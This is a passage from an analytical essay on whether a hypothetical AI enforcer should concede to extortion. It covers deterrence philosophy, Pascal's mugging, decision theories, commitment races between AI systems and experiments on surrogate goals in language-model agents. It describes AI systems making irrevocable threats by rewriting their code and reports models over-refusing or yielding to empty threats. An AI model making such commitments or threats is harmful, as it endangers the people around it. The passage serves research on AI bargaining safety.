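Suppose the enforcer has said for years that it grants no exemptions under threat, and Russia hides a pathogen in forty cities anyway. The search has failed, the deadline is an hour away, and nobody thinks Russia is bluffing. One argument for still refusing has three steps:

1. Always refusing was the best policy to adopt.
2. If it is rational to adopt a policy, it is rational to act on it.
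3. So it is rational to refuse Russia now.

The enforcer needs this argument only when refusing looks worse from this point on, perhaps because the harm is so large that little would be left to protect. If refusing will deter enough later extorters to make up for the deaths, the enforcer can refuse for that reason alone. In the 1980s, philosophers debated whether a good reason to adopt a policy of nuclear retaliation is also a good reason to carry it out.

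### Acting on a policy that has failed

David Gauthier defended this step in a 1984 article on deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he explained his general approach with a puzzle invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserable for a day. The scholar is very good at spotting liars, but he doesn't care whether you drink it.

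Kavka thought drinking would be irrational, because by morning you either have the money or you don't. But if you are sure of this at midnight, you can't sincerely intend to drink, so you get nothing. Gauthier thinks drinking is rational, because someone who would drink ends up ill for a day and a million dollars richer.

An enforcer's refusals have a similar structure. The enforcer benefits from what extorters expect beforehand, and the harm comes later, if somebody makes a threat anyway. But the toxin drinker already has his million, while the enforcer has just failed to deter Russia. Gauthier came to think this difference matters. In 1984 he held that someone whose threat fails should still carry it out, as long as making it was reasonable given what they knew at the time. By 1994 he thought the failure was new information, because it showed that the threat hadn't made the threatener's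 life go better, as it was supposed to.

He replaced his old view with a stricter test, under which carrying out a failed threat is rational if it belongs to a policy that still leaves the threatener better off than having no such policy. For example, a firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one price war and still profit from the policy overall.

Gauthier was writing about people who make threats, but his test also applies to an enforcer that refuses them. In the earlier comparison of policies, an enforcer that always conceded lost 60 a year. If refusing prevented that whole loss, the losses avoided so far would make up for a catastrophe of 1,000 after about 17 years, or sooner if the enforcer also counted the benefits it still expected. Making up for a catastrophe of 20,000 would take more than 300 years, and if nobody survives there are no later benefits to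 count. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent can't sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the agent if it failed. An enforcer that reasons the same way can't sincerely promise to refuse every doomsday threat.

### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, denies that an act is rational just because it follows from a policy that was rational to adopt. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. The victim can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both to pieces unless the victim gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the victim to keep the coconut and die.

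Gauthier could reply that the victim's disposition has turned out badly, so he no longer has to act on it. Parfit therefore changes the story so that ignoring threats once saved the victim's life. The victim is now better off overall for having acquired the disposition, even if acting on it now gets him killed. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, and he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Under a test that counts past benefits, he should still refuse and die. Parfit sees no reason why the victim should keep acting on a disposition just because it once benefited him.

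Gauthier had also argued that people who accept a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the disposition to act, and that the acts themselves are unwelcome side effects. In another of his examples, adapted from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threatening him is pointless. Taking the drug was rational, but its usefulness doesn't make it rational for the man, while drugged, to burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

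Parfit seems right about the coconut, although some decision theorists disagree because they think an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. The enforcer has reasons to refuse that the islander lacks, because other extorters are watching and it has made a promise. *On the Rationalist*, a paper about the toxin puzzle, denies that an intention amounts to a promise to oneself that one must honour. But the enforcer's policy is a promise to other people, some of whom disarmed because they believed it. The enforcer still has to weigh these reasons against the deaths in the forty cities, and the fact that the policy was good to adopt doesn't settle the matter.

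### Right to promise, wrong to carry out

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. Bluffing won't work, because spies would probably find out. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would punish the leaders responsible, but it would be wrong because it would also kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka argues that such situations have three strange consequences:

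- It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
- A rational and morally good person can't form that intention, because he knows he would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
- It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself, so that he becomes able to form it.

People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, but Kavka points out that a deterrent intention also affects how others behave, and that if it works, the act never happens. David Lewis agrees. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he argues that forming the intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different actions, so one can be right and the other wrong. In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Dworkin takes Gauthier's side on the moral question because he thinks that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

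The enforcer's position is morally easier than that of Kavka's nation in one respect. A nation that retaliates kills innocent people itself, which some moral views forbid whatever the consequences. An enforcer that refuses Russia doesn't kill anyone, so someone who holds such a view could condemn nuclear retaliation and still accept a policy of never conceding.

Kavka notes that a defender who can't trust himself to retaliate could hand the job to vengeful people or to a machine. The founders of an AI enforcer could likewise avoid corrupting themselves by building a machine that always refuses. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculations made sense only if an earlier commitment made retaliation certain, and a machine might provide that certainty. But the dilemma returns if anybody can override the machine. On Kavka's view, the founders might be right to build it without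 an override, and an engineer who later found a way to override it in the last hour might also be right to do so.

### How scale changes the best policy

Even if it is always rational to act on the best policy, refusing may not be the best policy when the threatened harm is enormous. The table varies only H, the harm if a threat is carried out. It keeps the earlier threat rates (0.1 a year for always refusing and two a year for always conceding), the 5% chance that a threat is carried out and the loss of 30 from an exemption.

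| H | Expected loss per year from refusing | Expected loss per year from conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 60 |
| 12,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 60 |

Refusing is better below 12,000 and worse above it. Deterrence works equally well in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row its rare failures do too much harm for refusing to be the better choice.

The reversal is uncertain, because an extorter who can do twenty times as much harm will probably want more than the same exemption. When H is 20,000, refusing a single threat adds an expected loss of 1,000, so an enforcer that looks at each case separately would concede anything worth less than that. If the average exemption caused a loss of more than 50, always refusing would again be the better policy. Extorters' fear of dying in the harm they threaten also helps the enforcer. If an extorter with a doomsday device would carry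 out only one threat in a hundred, the expected loss from refusing falls from 100 a year to 20.

The choice also depends on what happens to the device after a concession. Under the figures in the table, if an enforcer always refuses, there is about a 39% chance that at least one threat will be carried out in a century. An enforcer that always concedes grants 200 exemptions in that time. If each exemption leaves behind a doomsday device with a 1% chance of ever going off by accident, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will.

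The case for conceding is strongest when an extorter really can cause a civilisational disaster, makes a modest demand, and will hand over the weapon once he gets what he wants, though every extorter would claim to meet these conditions.

### Conceding only above a threshold

An obvious compromise is to refuse ordinary threats and concede to those above some threshold, such as the 12,000 at which the two policies break even. The enforcer would then refuse if someone threatened to black out a city, but concede if someone threatened to wipe out humanity.

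If the threshold is public, extorters know how much harm they need to threaten. A threat of 1,000 against forty cities is 25 per city, so Russia would need to hide its pathogen in 480 cities to reach the threshold. That is harder, but a government that can do it in forty cities might eventually manage 480. Someone who holds digital minds hostage would only need more computers. Several small extorters could also pool their hostages. The enforcer would be rewarding people for building larger weapons, some of which might go off by accident or end up with someone who wants to use them.

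Parfit raises a similar compromise in a note about the islander, who might have learned to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Gauthier answered that any such qualification could make the disposition less valuable. This is easy to see on an island with one bomber, who would just make every threat disastrous.

If the threshold were higher, fewer extorters could threaten enough harm to reach it. If only three governments could, the enforcer could watch those three closely. But they would probably be the most powerful governments in the world, and other states might reasonably see the threshold as an exemption for great powers.

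The enforcer could instead keep the threshold secret. Suppose extorters think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5,000 and 20,000. An extorter who would gain as much from success as he would lose from failure will make a threat if he thinks it has more than an even chance of working, so he has to threaten more than 12,500. One who would lose four times what he could gain needs more than an 80% chance, so he has to threaten more than 17,000. Secrecy therefore deters cautious extorters better than reckless ones, and it still gives everyone a reason to build a bigger weapon. An enforcer known to refuse every threat would deter both kinds.

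The threshold would also be hard to keep secret. If the enforcer refuses a threat of 10,000 and concedes to one of 14,000, everyone who hears about it knows that the threshold lies between them. If the enforcer is a machine, the inspectors who check that it can't concede would also find the threshold in its instructions. Letting a president decide in extreme cases avoids writing a number down, but extorters would then study the president to estimate when he or she would concede.

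### Pascal's Mugging

An extorter might not need a weapon against an enforcer that simply multiplies probabilities by harms. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mugger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. That makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

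The enforcer's earlier rule was to concede when qH is greater than E, where q is how much refusing raises the probability that the threat is carried out, H is the threatened harm, and E is the harm from granting the exemption. Suppose a man with no evidence says that he has trapped so many digital minds on hidden computers that H is 1,000 quadrillion. If q is one in 10 quadrillion, qH is 100. If E is 30, the enforcer should concede under this rule.

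One answer is to cap the harm the enforcer assigns to any outcome. If it never puts H above 20,000, it will concede an exemption worth 30 only when q is more than 0.15%, so it will refuse the man with the imaginary computers. But once H reaches the limit, the enforcer stops caring about additional victims. If 20,000 stands for the deaths of everyone on Earth, the enforcer would treat the destruction of a thousand inhabited planets as no worse. The limit also doesn't help against a believable threat to kill everyone on Earth.

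Another answer is to believe a claim less as it gets more extreme. Bostrom's Pascal does this at first. He gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times the contents. In *Counting on numbers* (2009), the philosopher Peter Baumann finds it interesting that the mugger doesn't object to this.

This solves the problem only if q falls fast enough as the threatened harm grows. Suppose the enforcer puts q at 1% for a threat of 1,000, so that qH is 10. If q halves every time the threatened harm doubles, qH stays at 10 however much the extorter exaggerates. If q falls by only a quarter each time, qH reaches almost 34 after three doublings, and the enforcer concedes.

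The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason, known as the leverage penalty, for belief to fall this fast. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a huge number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should doubt it in proportion to the number. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could lead people to dismiss claims that are probable enough to take seriously. The objection is especially relevant to a global enforcer, whose decisions really would affect billions of people.

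An extorter can also avoid making extreme claims. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get Pascal to buy him a pint by citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions will affect it. A government could similarly pressure the enforcer by threatening to stop funding its own share of asteroid detection, which would increase the risk of extinction by a tiny but real amount.

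A third answer is to refuse all threats, however large the threatened harm. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that this works against a mugger who threatens torture but not against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. An extorter could similarly promise to create a quadrillion happy minds in return for an exemption, though an enforcer with no authority to sell exemptions could ignore that too. But refusing all threats treats the man with no evidence the same as a government that has proved it has the pathogen, so the enforcer must again decide whether to let forty cities die.

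It is better to separate these cases by evidence. If an extorter offers none, conceding may be about as likely to set off some equally vast harm as refusing is, which makes q close to zero. The enforcer could also adopt a rule of ignoring any threat with a q below, say, one in a thousand. To get past that threshold, an extorter has to prove something, and the proof may help the enforcer find his weapon. He could get past a threshold based on the size of the harm just by claiming more hostages.

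Such a rule has to be in place beforehand. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story, and in it a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility when he plans for future muggings. An enforcer under pressure could easily be wrong by a factor of a million about a probability as small as one in 10 quadrillion. But it still shouldn't ignore unlikely threats when there are many of them. If it faces a thousand independent threats, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being carried out, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be.

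### What the hostages can claim

If Russia releases the pathogen, Russia is responsible for the deaths. Farrell (1990), in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, bases the right to self-defence on a principle about wrongdoers who force others to choose between harming them and being harmed, and he thinks it can also justify some deterrent violence. The principle would support the enforcer in killing the officers who were about to release the pathogen. It gives less support to a refusal, because the harm would fall on the people in the forty cities, who have done nothing wrong.

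The enforcer can't settle the question by saying that it only allows deaths and doesn't cause them, because that is true both if it refuses and Russia releases the pathogen and if it concedes and Russia invades Poland. But by conceding, it would also be giving permission for the conquest it had promised the Poles to prevent, and some people would think that wrong even if it saved more lives.

Kavka assumes that the most useful act overrides other moral considerations when a vast amount is at stake and people will probably suffer serious injustice if that act isn't done. This helps justify adopting a policy of refusal, but when the threat is about to be carried out, the same assumption would favour conceding if that would save far more people than it harmed.

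A hostage in one of the forty cities could object that the enforcer promised to protect her from mass murder and is now sacrificing her to deter extorters who may never appear. The best reply is that the policy of refusing made her safer too, before anyone knew which cities Russia would choose. If she had been as likely as anyone else to become a hostage, she would have had good reason to accept the policy.

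This reply is much weaker for people who were always more likely to be hostages. The citizens of a dictatorship are the easiest for their government to threaten, and they probably had no say in the enforcer's mandate. The reply fails completely for digital minds that an extorter creates after the policy is in place, since the policy never made them safer. But conceding for their sake would give others a reason to create more minds to threaten.

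People whom later extorters would endanger also have a claim on the enforcer, even though nobody knows who they are. They may greatly outnumber today's hostages, because in the example always conceding leads to twenty times as many threats as always refusing. But their claim counts in favour of refusing only if refusing would deter some of those extorters. Otherwise, it can't justify letting today's hostages die. An enforcer that refuses still owes today's hostages any help that doesn't reward Russia, including evacuation, medicine and a search that continues after the deadline.

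## What it would take for an enforcer to be unexploitable

An unexploitable enforcer is not necessarily a safe one. If it refuses to grant Russia an exemption and loses forty cities as a result, it has given Russia nothing, but it has failed the people in those cities.

### Unexploitable and invulnerable

An enforcer is unexploitable if no agent with accurate beliefs about it can expect to gain by threatening it. Let G be what an extorter gains from a concession, L what he loses if the enforcer refuses, and s the probability that the threat succeeds, with gains and losses measured against making no threat. The enforcer is unexploitable if, for every agent and every threat that agent could make:

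- s × G ≤ (1 − s) × L

A threat is unprofitable on average if s, the chance that the enforcer pays, is no greater than L / (G + L), where G is what the threatener gains if the enforcer pays and L is what she loses if he refuses. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press a button, which would cost her $500. If she always presses it when Bob refuses, he can pay up to a third of the time without making her threat profitable. If she can back down at no cost, L is zero and Bob must never pay. He could also fine her $500 for the threat whenever he refuses, which would bring the limit back to a third.

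An enforcer is invulnerable if nobody can harm it, either directly or through hostages. Being invulnerable doesn't make an enforcer unexploitable, or vice versa. If it always refuses extortion, it is unexploitable even when someone has planted a pathogen in forty cities. But an enforcer whose hostages are all safe can still be exploited if it believes a false threat, such as one from a man who pretends to have computers full of digital minds.

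Three kinds of agent may carry out threats against an enforcer that never pays. A mistaken extorter thinks it will give in, perhaps because his advisers are afraid to tell him otherwise. A spiteful one wants the harm anyway and treats a concession as a bonus. A committed one learned of the enforcer's policy only after starting a timer he can't stop. The definition doesn't limit how often such agents appear, so a catastrophe could still happen under an enforcer that meets it perfectly.

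### What three decision theories tell Bob

Decision theories, which are formal accounts of how to choose rationally, disagree about threats. Suppose Alice predicts how Bob would respond to a threat with 95% accuracy. She threatens him only if she expects him to pay, and she can't back down once she has made the threat.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects from now on. When the threat arrives, Alice has already made her forecast, and nothing Bob does can change it. He can pay and keep $9,000 or refuse and lose everything, so he pays. Alice usually foresees this, and he ends up with $9,050 on average.

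Functional decision theory is a successor to the "timeless" theory that *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses. Under it, Bob chooses as if he were setting the output of his decision procedure everywhere, including in other people's predictions of it. If his procedure refuses, Alice will probably have predicted this and left him alone. She threatens him by mistake only 5% of the time, so he averages $9,500. Refusing is the better choice unless her predictions are wrong more than one time in eleven.

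Under updateless decision theory, Bob should follow the policy that looked best before he learned anything about his situation. This can differ from what functional reasoning recommends if Bob discovers that Alice made no forecast and just set the button on a timer. His refusal then has no connection with her threat, so functional reasoning seems to favour paying. But if people like Bob pay those who don't forecast, every Alice has a reason to stop forecasting, and Bob can expect to end up with $9,000. Suppose that if he refuses them too, only 5% of Alices set a timer anyway and the rest leave him alone. He then averages $9,500, so an updateless Bob refuses, even though he loses everything in this case. A functional theorist could reply that an Alice who stops forecasting because people like Bob pay has in effect made a forecast about Bob.

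Alice's decision theory also affects what she does. A causal Alice who hasn't bound herself to press the button won't press it after a refusal. An updateless Alice might not make threats. She could reason that she was once as likely to be the victim as the extorter, and that if she decides to extort, others who think like her will too.

An enforcer's designers don't have to settle the dispute between causal and updateless decision theory. Even a causal reasoner would build an enforcer that refuses to give in to extortion, provided extorters will forecast its behaviour after it is built. Causal and updateless designers disagree mainly about whether to override that refusal once a threat has arrived.

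### Why better prediction doesn't settle the outcome

If Alice and Bob can each predict the other perfectly, it is tempting to conclude that Bob will refuse, Alice will foresee this, and she will leave him alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the opposite story is just as plausible. Alice binds herself to press the button, Bob foresees this, and he pays. Each player wants a policy that ignores the other's policy:

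| | Bob refuses whatever Alice does | Bob pays if Alice is committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens whatever Bob does** | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| **Alice threatens only if Bob would pay** | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning neither player could do better by changing policy alone. Bob is safe in the bottom left and pays in the top right. If both players insist on ignoring each other, they end up in the top left, which is the worst outcome for both.

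Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage. If the enforcer can read Russia's plans perfectly but Russia can't read the enforcer's, Russia can commit itself and be sure the enforcer knows, while the enforcer can't be sure Russia knows about its commitments. To benefit from those commitments, a very intelligent enforcer would have to make itself easy for less intelligent governments to understand.

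Potential victims can push the outcome towards the bottom left by agreeing that they will all refuse to give in and will punish anyone who threatens one of them. But extorters can also coordinate, and prediction does not inherently favour the victims.

### Commitment races

If the first to commit wins, everyone has a reason to commit quickly. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless protecting their reputation gives them enough reason to resist. An agent loses the race by learning of the other's commitment before making its own, so the winner need not have committed earlier in time.

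Agents in such a race bind themselves before they have thought carefully. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but use slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war. The enforcer and a rival superintelligence could have a similar conflict if the enforcer counts any refusal of inspection as a threat and the rival counts any demand for inspection as one. Both could keep their promises never to yield, and destroy a great deal as a result.

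Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against than a person. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly things would have gone if she could have made any threat credible.

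Some people think superintelligent systems would solve the problem of commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw. That left the more modest hope that a small overlap between two sides' demands need not escalate into disaster. Kokotajlo himself isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

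### Testing a set of rules for extortion

Game theorists can check whether some simple sets of rules are open to this kind of pressure. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others have committed to. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, can work this way because their creators lose control of them and everyone can read them.

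In one game, a player with a coin can keep it or hand it over, and the other player can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, since nobody would destroy the world over it. But the second player gets the coin if he can deploy a program that triggers annihilation unless he receives it. A game is Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves the players' equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The coin game fails this test, and so would an enforcer that grants an exemption whenever a doomsday device is sure to go off otherwise.

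An extorter can also threaten to punish the victim for trying to protect itself. Incoming British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy that can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Russia could similarly threaten to release its pathogen if the principals adopt a rule against concessions. This is another reason to bind the enforcer from its first day.

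Small details can decide whether a system passes the test. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In one, the seller can commit to withholding the goods unless the buyer promises to falsely report that they never arrived, a dispute that costs her the deposit. The seller gains nothing, so the attack matters only if he is at least slightly malicious. The other scheme sends disputes to an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes, so a false dispute could cost the seller money and the attack no longer works.

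Third parties can help if they commit early enough. In another of the games, one player threatens a second, and a third can promise in advance to reduce the harm if the threat is carried out. The victim then has no reason to give in. If the third player commits last, the promise is useless, because everyone knows he will then do whatever suits him. A government with a large stock of vaccines could help the forty cities in this way if it committed to sharing them before Russia made its threat.

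Checking for resilience is quick when there are two players who can see each other's moves. With more players the problem is computationally hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Some large systems may still be easy to analyse, but designers shouldn't expect to prove that rules for 200 governments leave no opening for extortion. They can at least test the rules assuming that everyone can make commitments, because Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient when many players can commit stays resilient when fewer can.

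### Telling a threat from an offer

An enforcer that ignores threats still has to respond to honest offers, and the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, many countries punish people who fail to help someone in an emergency. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that such laws are technically extortion if an egoist would otherwise have walked past, yet most people are better off with them. A machine that followed a simple definition of extortion could easily misclassify these laws.

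An enforcer would benefit from a formula for fair bargains that doesn't reward the power to destroy. Some well-known formulas do reward it, entitling a player who invents a worse torture device to a larger share. In September 2022, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong writing as Diffractor proposed an alternative called the ROSE value. LessWrong lists it under *values handshakes*, its term for deals in which agents merge their goals instead of fighting.

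In the simplest case, one player acts and the other can only pay. The payer gives the actor just enough to match what the actor could have gained by acting selfishly, and keeps the rest. Suppose Alice can press a button that harms Bob. If she gains nothing by pressing it, Bob owes her nothing, however much damage it would do. If pressing it would earn her $10, Bob owes her $10, even if it would do $1,000 of damage. In larger games, the ROSE value averages over who has the initiative, so neither player benefits just from going first.

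The formula can be hard on honest traders. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and must either sell it or throw it away. His selfish gain from throwing it away is zero, so his customer owes him almost nothing. He can solve this by agreeing on a price before he bakes. Similarly, an enforcer would have to agree on payment in advance with a laboratory that might develop a cure. If the enforcer waited until the cure existed and then treated any request for payment as a threat to withhold it, laboratories would stop working on cures.

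Diffractor's proposal resists plain threats of destruction, but a player can still gain from some conditional threats, because the formula can't easily distinguish them from conditional rewards. Some games also have several ROSE solutions, so the players may argue about which one to use. Diffractor later described a replacement meant to deal with conditional threats, but much of the work on it remained to be done.

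An extorter can also reject the formula. If the enforcer concludes that it owes Russia nothing and Russia disagrees, the pathogen is still a threat. The formula mainly helps the enforcer distinguish fair deals from concessions to somebody's power to destroy.

### Giving extorters a harmless target

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann suggested making threats less dangerous rather than less profitable. He imagines someone who fears death threats and therefore changes her own values so that she cares enormously about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extorter can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still hand over her money, but if she refuses and the extorter carries out his threat, he only makes a sphere.

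This is a surrogate goal, and it is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain in a way that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. If p stands for everyone's original strategies, f(p) for the changed ones and uᵢ for party i's payoff, the condition is:

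- uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p that they might have started with

The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, because each keeps its original demands. Suppose one AI system demands half of a disputed resource, while another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will fight over the resource without doomsday devices. They would still fail to agree on how to divide it, but they would lose far less. They could also agree to simulate a war instead of fighting a real one, and to honour the result.

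For the enforcer, the harmless substitute might be the extorter's own money. Russia would threaten to burn a billion dollars of its money unless it could annex Poland, and the enforcer would take this as seriously as a threat to release the pathogen. Suppose the enforcer concedes to two threats in five, losing 30 each time it concedes and an expected 50 each time it refuses. Its average loss is then 42 per threat. If every extorter threatened to burn money instead, the enforcer would lose nothing by refusing, and its average loss would fall to 12.

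The remaining 12 is the loss from the exemptions that extorters still win, so a surrogate goal doesn't make an enforcer unexploitable. It deals with the harm that even an unexploitable enforcer can suffer when someone carries out a threat that failed.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much of the company's own money as the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as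 spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in, and compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained the surrogate goal and told the model to adopt it.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further, on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model checked for a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the matching ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
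- **Three steps with trained translation:** this was the same, except that they fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the models' ordinary behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. To measure these, the researchers used 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, where the model should have behaved as it did before:

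| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Poor | Just over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10% if it didn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some unrelated tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were usable.

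In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and the researchers had to change the instructions to get more varied behaviour. A model that always refuses can trivially adopt a surrogate goal by refusing surrogate threats too. Other models gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones until the researchers instructed them not to. An extortionist could easily exploit an enforcer with that weakness without holding any hostages.

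The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions more reliably. But the experiment showed only that a victim can respond in the right way. It left out the extorter, so it didn't show whether anyone would choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the matching response is much harder to specify when a victim can fight back or when a threat draws in a third party.

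### What a hostage-taker would have to accept

Russia would have to believe that the enforcer really cares about the burning money. People have good reason to doubt this, since an enforcer that only pretended to care would get the benefit of harmless threats without conceding to them. Inspectors would need to verify the enforcer's goals, which involves all the difficulties of verifying that it can't concede.

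The exchange also has to be about as attractive to Russia as the original threat. Baumann warns that if a surrogate goal makes extortion less profitable, extorters may punish the victim for adopting it by attacking what the victim originally cared about. If it makes extortion more profitable, there will be more of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the substitute slightly easier to carry out than the real threat, to compensate the extorter for the risk that it won't work. But Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. Russia knows what it would lose by releasing the pathogen, and has a reason to understate that loss.

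Russia must also keep its demands the same. If it knows that a failed negotiation will end in a bonfire instead of an epidemic, it may ask for Lithuania as well as Poland. Researchers are therefore looking for conditions under which taking part gives nobody a reason to demand more. One candidate is that each side demands what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part. A stricter one is that each side demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other would refuse. Researchers haven't settled which is necessary.

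Carrying out a doomsday threat would kill the extorter, so a substitute that is as bad for him but harmless to everyone else would be to kill only himself. He might accept this if he made the threat purely to win an exemption. A cult that wanted everyone dead wouldn't accept it, and neither would a ruler who wanted revenge or needed to look terrifying at home.

A surrogate threat, such as a threat to burn money, should count only if the extorter shows that he could have carried out the original threat. Otherwise almost any rich person could extort the enforcer, even one who couldn't have made a real threat. But if the original threat was to release a pathogen, the extorter still has to build it to meet this requirement, and it could leak.

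The principals may find the arrangement harder to accept than Russia does. They would be telling the Poles that, to keep money from being burned, a machine might let Russia invade Poland. Voters who don't care about the money would demand that someone override the machine, and extorters who expected this would go back to threatening cities.

An enforcer that never concedes avoids this problem because it would ignore both kinds of threat. It could still invite extorters to burn money, in the hope that someone who had threatened by mistake and felt he had to keep his word would do so harmlessly. The invitation has little downside, but he would have to persuade his own audience that burning money counted as keeping his word.

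### Must the enforcer be unexploitable?

The argument that it must has four premises:

1. Some agents will be able to extort the enforcer.
2. If it is exploitable, some of them will try.
3. A concession to one will spread until the rules no longer hold.
4. The enforcer can be made unexploitable.

The first premise is nearly certain for ordinary hostages, since every government can reach its own citizens. It is less certain for doomsday capabilities, whose availability depends on how cheap the technology becomes and how well the enforcer controls it.

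The second premise is plausible over a long period. Most governments that could threaten a massacre don't, because they fear retaliation, need allies or find the idea repugnant. But if each of 200 governments had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making such a threat in any year, the enforcer would face one about every five years. AI systems could raise the rate if they make commitments easily and have fewer scruples.

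The third premise is the weakest, because few others copied the extorters in the historical cases, though more might have if they could have made the same threats. But the premise isn't needed for a rule that one exemption can defeat. For example, if the enforcer lets one state build a rival superintelligence, it may not matter whether a second state asks for the same exemption.

The fourth premise is only partly true. Designers could probably build a machine that refuses nearly every threat, but they would also have to convince extorters that it will refuse and stop the principals from overriding it. Under the definition above, an enforcer is unexploitable by an extorter with nothing to lose, such as a dying dictator, only if that extorter has no chance of success. No real institution can guarantee that, so an enforcer that is unexploitable by nearly every government could still be exploitable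 by such an extorter.

An exploitable enforcer could still be useful even if all four premises were true. Police forces sometimes give in to hostage-takers, and most people would still rather have police than not. An enforcer that prevented nine wars in ten and gave in to extortion on the tenth might still be much better than none. The argument is strongest for rules that a single exemption can defeat. For those rules, the founders should insist on an enforcer that is as close to unexploitable as they can manage, but they have more choice for the others.

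### Recovering from a concession

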